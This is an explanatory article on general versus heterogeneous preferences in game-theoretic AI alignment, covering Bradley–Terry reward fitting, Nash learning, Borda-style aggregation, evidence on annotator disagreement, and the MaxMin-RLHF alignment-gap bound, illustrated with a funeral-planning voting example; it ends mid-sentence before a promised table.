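# General and heterogeneous preferences in game-theoretic AI alignment

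## What are general and heterogeneous preferences?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Developers align language models, the programs behind chatbots, largely by collecting human judgments. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they marked. But people disagree about which answer is better, so someone has to decide what the model should learn from conflicting judgments.

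Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Researchers apply it to AI alignment in two ways. Those who study *general preferences* pool everyone's judgments into a single table of vote shares and look for a model that no rival model would beat in those votes. Those who study *heterogeneous preferences* represent the preferences of conflicting people or groups separately and look for a rule to combine them. Both approaches grew out of dissatisfaction with the standard way of training on human judgments, and they use much of its vocabulary.

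### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Someone must first specify that reward, which is easy for a board game and very hard for "a helpful answer". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the way around this difficulty to two independent 2011 papers on inferring the goal from people's comparisons. This approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

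OpenAI used this procedure to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, for about 13,000 prompts, some of them the contractors' own. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original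 GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these preferences were those of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and they left open how such models behave on prompts where people disagree.

A reward model gives each answer one score, while the contractors only ever said which answer they liked better. The bridge between the two is usually the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(y) for the score of answer y. The model then assumes that the chance of someone preferring y to another answer y′ is

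P(y over y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))] = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic curve. Only the difference of the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training searches for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable.

What reinforcement learning then adjusts is the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, it is to maximise

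average reward of π's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over the answers that π gives, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. Developers include it because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The weight β sets the price of moving away, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the start. (Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write β for the inverse of this weight, and there a larger β means the opposite.)

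The best policy under this objective has π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so it depends strongly on β. Suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability and their scores differ by one point, so that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring one. With β = 1, the trained policy gives that answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives that answer 99.995% of the time, although still only 73% of people prefer it.

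Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, inverts this formula to calculate an answer's reward from how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under the starting model. This lets DPO train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

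### Vote shares, winners and cycles

Bradley–Terry is an assumption about a more basic object, the preference function. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) starts from this function itself. For a given prompt, P(y over y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, which can be read as the share of the population that would vote for y over y′. The shares for y and y′ add up to one, and the definition involves no scores.

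Voting theorists have studied such tables since the eighteenth century, and two of their terms recur in this literature. A Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer in a head-to-head comparison. A table may have no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet cycle arises when majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

The majority preferences of a population can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives about the smallest example. Three raters of equal weight rank three alternatives in the orders a b c, b c a and c a b. Two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a.

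The next example adds a fourth answer and a large minority. Someone asks a chatbot how to arrange a parent's funeral. Answers a, b and c propose three secular ceremonies, and d proposes a religious one. A majority of 60% consists of three equally large types, who rank the secular plans in the three orders above and all put d last. The other 40% want d and are indifferent among the rest. Between two answers they like equally, their votes split evenly, a convention that Halpern and colleagues also mention for ties. The votes, in percent of the population, are as follows.

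| Share | Ranking | a against b | b against c | c against a | a, b or c against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | a, b, c, d | 20–0 | 20–0 | 0–20 | 20–0 |
| 20% | b, c, a, d | 0–20 | 20–0 | 20–0 | 20–0 |
| 20% | c, a, b, d | 20–0 | 0–20 | 20–0 | 20–0 |
| 40% | d, then a, b and c equally | 20–20 | 20–20 | 20–20 | 0–40 |
| **All** | | **60–40** | **60–40** | **60–40** | **60–40** |

So a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and each of them beats d, always by 60 to 40, which means there is no Condorcet winner. The people who want d are a minority in the sense that their favoured answer loses the majority comparisons, whether or not they form a religious or ethnic group. Yet d is the most common first choice, with 40% against 20% for each of the others.

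No set of scores reproduces this table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60 to 40 vote requires a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The differences r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) would each have to equal this value, for a total of about 1.22. But their sum is always zero because the scores cancel, so a reward model trained on these votes must predict some of the vote shares incorrectly.

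An invented example doesn't show that real judgments often form cycles. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments on AI-generated graphics, provides evidence against this. Independent, purely random rankings would have produced cycles in 21.1% of cases. The observed rate was at or below that figure on all nine criteria, which included typography and colour accuracy, and significantly below it on four. Rival factions among the designers should have raised the rate. A weak shared ranking with individual noise fits the data better. Designers presumably share much of their training, so this result may not apply to a dispute about funerals, where people differ over values. It is still a reason to treat cycles as a possibility that methods must handle, and to require evidence before calling them typical.

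### Two meanings of "general"

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups game-theoretic work on alignment under three challenges. One is preference diversity, which it divides into general and heterogeneous preference. It describes general preference alignment as steering a model towards "broadly shared human judgments". Heterogeneous preference alignment tries to balance the conflicting values of different parties, including minority concerns, whereas fitting a model to one dominant preference would neglect some of them. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made nearly the same distinction a year earlier, with separate headings for general human preference and heterogeneity.

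Sun and colleagues explain the word "general" differently. They argue that reward-based training can capture only transitive preferences, those without cycles, whereas a preference function can also express intransitive ones. The Nash-learning papers use the word in this sense. Munos and colleagues call a preference model general if it makes no Bradley–Terry assumption. Such a model applies even when people's judgments differ, and they recommend it partly because it might better reflect the *diversity* of human preferences.

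Preferences can be general in one sense but not the other. The vote shares in the funeral example contain a cycle, so they require a general preference function in the Nash-learning sense, but they are far from broadly shared judgment. Where most people agree that a is better than b and b is better than c, the judgments are broadly shared, but ordinary scores may be enough to describe them. Cai and colleagues still place the Nash-learning papers under general preference, which makes more sense if "shared" means "pooled".

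I think the two lines of work divide over pooling. Work on general preferences merges people's judgments into vote shares before the search for a policy begins, so the method has the 60 to 40 split but no record of who was on which side. A second population could produce the same vote shares as the funeral example if everyone in it were alike and undecided, with each person picking a over b six times out of ten and choosing between every other pair in the table at the matching rate. This population has no minority to protect, but a method that uses only the shares must treat the two populations the same way. Work on heterogeneous preferences needs to tell them apart, so it needs data on which judgments come from the same people, or a way to infer this.

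*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone do not identify the mix of annotator types behind them. The paper also lists cycles and differences between annotators as two separate violations of the Bradley–Terry model. They are separate, but "violation" is a little strong for differences between annotators, because the model can still predict their votes. If a population splits 60 to 40 over just two answers, a score difference of 0.41 fits the votes exactly, but the score can't be read as a quality that everyone perceives more or less clearly.

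### Who the players are

"Game" also refers to several situations in this literature, so it helps to check who the players are in each. In the technical sense, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors are in equilibrium when both choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, because no other strategy does better against an opponent who plays this way.

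In Nash learning, the players are two policies that answer the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its answer, so the two payoffs add up to one. Without the KL penalty, a policy in equilibrium with a copy of itself gets at least half the votes against any rival. It gets exactly half against its copy, so if a rival could get more than half against it, one player would gain by switching to that rival. Munos and colleagues train toward this equilibrium, with a KL penalty on both policies whose weight they write as τ instead of β. People's votes determine the payoffs, but people are not players in this game. The second policy is an opponent that the developers set up to expose weaknesses in the first.

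Groups of people can be the players instead, each with a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that group. Cai and colleagues write this down for n players. Player i chooses a policy πᵢ and receives Uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), and the choices form an equilibrium if no player can raise its own Uᵢ by changing πᵢ alone. A single chatbot fits the scheme awkwardly. The groups in the funeral example have one model between them, and none has a policy of its own to change. Much of the work therefore has the developer choose one policy π that maximises

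W(π) = F(U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π)),

where F is a welfare function, a rule that turns the groups' utilities into one number. F may add the utilities up, for instance, or pick out the smallest.

Cai and colleagues file this kind of welfare maximisation under "non-game", which is defensible, since only one party decides anything. It does mean that much of the heterogeneous half of a survey of game theory consists of optimisation. It also puts a method called Pessimistic Nash Bargaining on the non-game side and Nash learning on the other, though both take their name from the same man. (Bargaining theory asks how parties would divide a gain by agreement; most textbooks count it as game theory.)

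In their comparison of methods, Cai and colleagues define robustness for general preferences as a win rate of at least 50% against any other policy, and for heterogeneous preferences as a guarantee for the worst-off group. A policy can easily meet the first definition without meeting the second. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% want the only alternative, a policy that always gives the majority's answer gets at least half the votes against any other policy, but the 40% never get the answer they want.

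People who give feedback become players when they can choose what to report. Someone who expects the developer to average everyone's ratings has a motive to exaggerate. Mechanism design, the part of game theory that constructs rules for players who behave this way, looks for strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Most of what Cai and colleagues call "multi-player games" under heterogeneous preferences concerns strategic reporting, which they describe as the main issue in that category.

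In the game between policies, a person who wants the religious funeral is part of a 40% vote share. A welfare function includes her utility along with her group's, if someone can measure it. When reports are strategic, she has to decide what to tell the developer.

Researchers have started to combine the approaches. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) tests Nash learning on a population of three annotator groups: one that likes long analytical texts, one that likes short and decisive ones, and one that wants both strengths and weaknesses acknowledged. The task is to continue film reviews from their first sentence, with 8,000 prompts and eight candidate continuations for each. Before pooling, each group has its own Bradley–Terry scores and therefore its own table of vote shares. The groups are artificial. The experimenters wrote each group's tastes into the scoring,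 so they knew from the start who belonged to which group and what each group wanted.

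## How much do people disagree about what a model should say?

With real people, researchers have to measure disagreement, and the result depends a good deal on which answers they show.

People mostly agree on which of two ordinary model outputs is better. In *TaP* (2025), which presents an automatic method for generating preference data, annotators compared two models' answers to each of 300 prompts, with ties allowed. They agreed with one another almost 80% of the time.

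In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found wide differences in which answers people preferred when the answers were chosen to differ in values. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension of values, such as religious tradition against secular reason. A third was balanced, and the fourth was the default output of Meta's Llama model. In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around "balanced", but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each combination of values. The distribution has one broad hump rather than two separate camps.

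A model's ordinary outputs can hide such differences. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user struggling with a loss. As in the funeral example, some people want the chatbot to affirm their faith and others want secular comfort. If the model only ever writes secular answers, comparing them can't show that some people want a religious one. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer with traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers also had an AI judge pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, and fine-tuned models on its choices. Models trained on the usual answers beat the originals on that value little more often than chance, while those trained on the diverse answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

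*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics and rated up to four models' answers to their opening message on a scale of 1 to 100. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of coming first when it appeared beside three random others. Chance alone would give 25%, so people do share some tastes, but no single model would have been most people's first choice.

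### Which questions divide people

Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what matters in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness got average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants broadly agreed that a model should be accurate and useful, but disagreed about whether it should share their values.

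Style and length had small effects in PRISM. Longer answers, numbered points and a closing question raised ratings, while line breaks and refusals lowered them, but such features explained only 6% of the variation. The researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words, which limited how much length could affect ratings. These are also average effects, which would look the same whether everyone mildly liked longer answers or a divided population leaned slightly toward them.

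People's preferences between models change when they discuss contested political and moral subjects. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those without a set theme, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. People also preferred different answers across clusters of near-identical prompts. In one such cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

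People often disagree about what is offensive or unsafe. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had more than a hundred Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An expert disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations, including 30% where the expert saw a danger and the majority did not. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the DICES ratings, 0.27 for a large set of toxicity ratings and 0.44 for ratings of politeness.

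People comparing two models in ordinary conversation often see no difference in safety. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk about any topic they liked with two anonymous models at once, drawn from a pool of 28. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but declared an overall tie only 10% of the time.

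Disagreement about facts may simply be error. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) examines how annotators scored the correctness of answers to health questions. The question accounted for about 34% of the variance in scores and the annotator for only about 1%, so the difficulty of the concept mattered far more than who was scoring. The rest presumably includes real differences between the answers. Here it makes sense to look for the right score rather than to represent every annotator's view. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, though. Hosking and colleagues (2024), cited by Petrova and colleagues, found that human raters under-report factual errors and that an assertive tone biases their feedback.

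### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Standard training treats conflicting labels as noisy estimates of one right answer. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training and discard the minority labels. If most disagreement comes from mistakes and indifference, this loses little, and there are few minority preferences to protect.

Agreement rates between people can't alone show how much their preferences differ, because mistakes also cause disagreement. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer but marks the wrong one 11% of the time. Two people then agree with probability 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%. They also agree about 80% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but, on each question, 11% of people prefer the other answer. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same person the same question twice. In the first case, people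 match their own earlier choice about 80% of the time, and in the second they always do.

The same test would distinguish the two populations that could have produced the funeral votes. If everyone chose between a and d again, people in the divided population would always repeat their choice, while people in the population where everyone is alike and undecided would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

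*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case for noise as a source of disagreement. It starts from survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Many seem to have had no opinion and to have offered one out of politeness. Other people form a preference on the spot and are influenced by the wording, so they choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate". Raters may also understand the task differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't expose the misunderstanding.

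Ghafouri and colleagues then tested PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. How developers treat inconsistent raters therefore matters a lot, but these results don't establish that most disagreement is noise. Removing random ratings would shift the mean, because they would average about 50 and pull it towards the middle. The mean would also shift if the inconsistent raters shared a minority view and the filter removed it. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

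There is little direct evidence from repeated labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their choices were unstable when they had first called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons, which were more consistent.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated pairs again with the answers in reverse order, every new rating fell within one point of the original. Different raters agreed less, with an alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The study measured similarity rather than preference, and "within one point" is a lenient standard. Still, people with stable but different standards would produce this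 pattern. On this evidence, noise is a serious problem for close calls but a poor explanation of strong preferences.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for careless work and still found high disagreement. They say separating sincere beliefs from error will take more work. To measure noise, individual differences and group differences together, researchers would need many people in each group to label the same items more than once. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built after their survey, has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. This helps researchers measure differences between people, but not how consistently each person labels the same prompt.

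### Differences between groups and within them

Some disagreement follows age or political outlook, so it is not all random error. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that when people labelled social media posts about US elections, whether they called a post speculation was associated with their ideology. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.27 for speculation and 0.17 for hate speech. For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of variance that lies between groups, which is about 7% for speculation and 3% for hate speech. The remaining variance lies within ideological groups, though part of it comes from differences between the posts.

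Demographics can account for a small share of the overall variation in people's judgments and still make a large difference on particular items. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), annotators marked tweets as sexist or not. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. At that ratio, if White annotators flag a tweet half the time, Black annotators would flag it 85% of the time, but if White annotators flag it 99% of the time, the rate for Black annotators would be almost the same. Group membership therefore matters most on borderline tweets, and an average over all the tweets obscures this.

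For preferences between chatbots, Petrova and colleagues found the largest differences by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so chance probably explains some of the movement. (The researchers all work at Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, and it has a commercial interest in careful sampling.)

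Demographics predict the safety ratings in the DICES dataset poorly, according to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that individual annotators have stable tendencies, while the effect of identity depends on the task. It also warns against inferring one person's judgments from their group. If a method gives each age or ethnic group one utility function, much of the disagreement may remain within the groups.

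### Whose views models match

In 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared the answers of language models, now long out of date, with US opinion polls. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), they found a substantial mismatch between the models' answers and the views of US demographic groups, even when they steered a model towards a particular group.

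Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, carried out a similar audit of ten newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to each model 20 times, took its most frequent answer, and compared this with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The score for one question is

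1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

so a gap of one step on a five-point question scores 0.8. Average scores ran from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. The models matched richer and better-educated people more closely, and people in more Western countries. Occupation and religion also made a difference. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in individual scores as all 15 social and demographic variables together, and the two combined explained considerably more than either.

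In this audit, Wightman and colleagues prompted the models only in English and dropped eight questions that some models would not answer. Most of those questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions, where the mismatch could well be larger. The score also favours models that give moderate answers, because a middle answer is never far from anyone's.

Survey answers may also differ from what a model tells its users, so Zhang and colleagues examined open-ended answers by 21 models from 2025 or earlier. In English, all the models leaned almost exclusively towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values. GPT-4o classified the answers and was 80% to 91% accurate on examples the researchers had labelled. The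 41% figure may therefore be somewhat off.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compares three methods for making models reproduce national distributions of opinion outside Europe. The fit was generally worst for low-resource countries, and none of the methods fully closed the gap.

### Who is missing from the data

PRISM includes only English speakers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it skews White, Western and educated. Its samples from individual countries are often too small to train country-specific models, according to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset for that purpose. Community Alignment is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But it covers the same five countries as the YouGov survey, none of them in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. It includes subsets balanced by age, gender and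 ethnicity, but not by education, which is one of the divides that Wightman and colleagues found.

A study can include members of a group without identifying them as such. The raters of the 350 DICES conversations gave their race, gender and age, and Petrova and colleagues analysed age, ethnicity and politics. Neither study would show whether religious people want different answers, so the 40% in the funeral example could be fully represented and still go unnoticed.

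Kirk and colleagues simulated the effect of letting an unrepresentative sample decide. They had random groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone, then checked how well it suited different parts of the population. When only White people chose, the population's average rating of the model was higher than when a representative group chose, but non-White people were worse off.

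## What does a single reward model do with conflicting judgments?

Even with a perfectly representative sample, a developer has to turn people's conflicting votes into one score per answer. Standard training does this by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, which amounts to applying a voting rule without anyone having chosen it. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the same rule for elections in the eighteenth century.

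### Fitting a reward is a way of counting votes

The Borda score of an answer is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by this score in an idealised case. There is one prompt, the vote shares for all pairs of answers are known, and the reward model can give each answer any score at all. Training then minimises the loss

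L(r) = − average over pairs (y, y′) of P(y over y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

If r(y) rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)].

At the best fit, this rate is zero for every answer y. The average predicted share therefore equals the average actual share, which is the Borda score:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it increases with r(y). So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. (The average includes y's comparison with itself, counted as a tie. If all answers come up equally often, leaving this out changes the scores but not their order.)

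The fit matches averages because it can't match everything. Four answers have six vote shares between them, but only three independent score differences.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Anderson and colleagues connected it to Borda voting in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2024. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the proof without regularisation.

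In the funeral example, the secular plans a, b and c each have a Borda score of (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.533, against the other three answers. The religious ceremony d scores 0.4. The best fit gives a, b and c equal rewards and d a reward lower by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so it correctly predicts the 60 to 40 votes against d. It also predicts a tie between each pair of secular plans, so it doesn't reproduce the cycle among them.

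The next table shows what happens when reinforcement learning uses these rewards on a starting model that gives all four answers equal probability.

| | a, b and c, each | d |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.533 | 0.4 |
| Fitted reward | 0.41 | 0 |
| Probability before training | 25% | 25% |
| Probability after training, β = 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Probability after training, β = 0.1 | 33.1% | 0.6% |

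Only the penalty and the starting model keep d's probability above zero, so the 18% is not a reduced share for the 40% who want d. Their votes determine the size of the reward gap, but with a small enough β any gap removes d almost completely. Without the penalty, d would get nothing, even if 49% of people wanted it. Training at β = 1 would leave d with 0.7% if the starting model gave it 1%, and with 61% if the starting model gave it 70%.

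*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) makes a similar point with two answers and an almost even split. Without regularisation, the policy always gives the answer that the slight majority prefers, so a tiny shift in opinion could reverse the outcome. With regularisation, the change is more gradual. If 51% of people prefer one answer and the starting model gives both equal probability, the trained policy gives the preferred answer 60% of the time at a regularisation strength of β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

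### Which answers the Borda rule favours

In the funeral example, more people rank the religious ceremony first than any other option, but everyone else ranks it last. An answer that many people find acceptable can get a high Borda score without being the favourite of a majority.

Suppose the chatbot's three answers are a secular plan, a mostly secular plan with a short prayer, and a full religious service. Sixty percent of people rank them in that order, and the other 40% rank the plan with the prayer first, then the full service, then the secular plan. The secular plan is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others 60 to 40, and its Borda score is 0.6. Only 40% of people prefer the plan with the prayer to the secular plan, but everyone prefers it to the full service, so its Borda score is (0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.7. A fitted reward model ranks the plan with the prayer first and predicts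 that about 58% of people prefer it to the secular plan, although only 40% do.

Here the single reward is highest for the option the 40% like best. Whether pooling judgments hurts a minority depends on how the majority ranks the minority's favourite, which can win if the majority ranks it second.

Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that Borda's rule favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be part of why chatbots can feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, but deliberate safety training would also make answers blander, so we can't tell from the blandness alone which is responsible.

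The rule changes if developers first take a majority vote on each comparison, as many do. A 60 to 40 vote then enters the data as a unanimous one, and the reward model ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, a rule Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In the example with the prayer, the secular plan comes first because it wins both its contests.

The change is worse for d in the original example. Because d wins none of its contests, the relabelled data contain no comparison in which anyone prefers it. The fit keeps improving as the reward for d falls, so no finite reward is optimal. In practice, the reward falls until regularisation or the end of training stops it. The training data would be exactly the same if d had 1% support instead of 40%.

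Developers who collect only one label per comparison may get a similar result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities, and any Condorcet winner, when a single person labels each comparison. This guarantee is limited because the majority on each pair is just that one person's label, and whether it matches the wider population's view depends partly on chance.

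### How much a group loses

Borda's rule determines the order of the answers, but not how much a group loses when it has to share a model with other groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive a lower bound on this loss and call the bound an impossibility result.

The people who give feedback can be divided into groups, where each group u has a share w of the feedback and its own preference function P_u. The pooled preference function is the average of the groups' functions, weighted by their shares. A single reward model is trained to fit this average, which may not match any group's preferences.

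The proof then goes from votes to rewards to policies. Chakraborty and colleagues measure the difference between two preference functions by total variation distance, which for a single pair of answers is just the difference between two vote shares. With two groups at distance ε from each other, the pooled function lies at distance ε(1 − w) from group u. A smaller group is therefore further from the average. (With more groups, ε is the amount by which u is further from some reference group than any other group is.)

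The next step assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. Let φ be the list of weights fitted to everyone's votes, φ_u the list that would fit group u alone, and D an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. Small changes in the weights can change the predicted votes only a little, so a difference in votes requires a difference in weights:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − w) / 4D.

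Chakraborty and colleagues call this the reward mismatch. To measure its effect on the policy, they compare two models by group u's own objective, its average reward minus the KL penalty. One is the model trained on the pooled reward, and the other is a model trained for group u alone. The difference is the alignment gap, and the theorem states that

alignment gap ≥ λ ε(1 − w) / (64 β² L D²).

λ is small when the features largely duplicate one another, and L is large when the policy gives some answers very little probability. Either can make the bound too small to matter much. The proof also has a slip in its last step, which requires the square of the reward mismatch. That square contains ε²(1 − w)², but the published bound has ε(1 − w). Since ε(1 − w) is never more than one, squaring it makes it smaller, so the proof supports a weaker bound than the theorem states. This weaker bound still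 grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

"Impossibility" is a misleading name for this result, because the theorem puts a lower limit on a loss but doesn't prove that no acceptable compromise exists. From the formula for the best policy, the alignment gap of any policy π for group u is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_u), where π_u is the policy trained for that group alone. The gap is zero only if the two policies are identical. So if two groups would want different models, any shared model has a positive gap for at least one of them, however the developer trains it. This includes the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, a model that maximises the value for the worst-off group.

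A small example with only answers a and d and a neutral starting model shows how the loss can be distributed. The 60% who are secular choose a nine times in ten, and the 40% who are religious choose d nine times in ten. Each group's reward is then about 2.2 points higher for its favourite than for the other answer, and 58% of all votes go to a. The table gives each group's alignment gap in points of its own reward.

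| Policy | Chance of a | Secular group's gap | Religious group's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, β = 1 | 58% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Even split, β = 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 96% | 0.07 | 2.10 |

At β = 1, the majority loses half as much as the minority. At β = 0.1, the minority bears almost the whole loss.

### Tests with a majority and a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They simulated two groups with different preferences. The majority, with 80% of the preference data, preferred whichever text a sentiment classifier rated more positive, while the minority, with 20%, preferred the shorter text. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

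These two preferences don't conflict much, since a review can be both short and enthusiastic. The researchers' method produced such reviews. So the experiment shows that a single reward can miss an available compromise, which the theorem alone would not establish.

Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 acted as two groups of annotators. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column below, which is not in the paper, weights the two accuracies by the groups' sizes in the training data. The total that Chakraborty and colleagues report is the plain average of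 the two.

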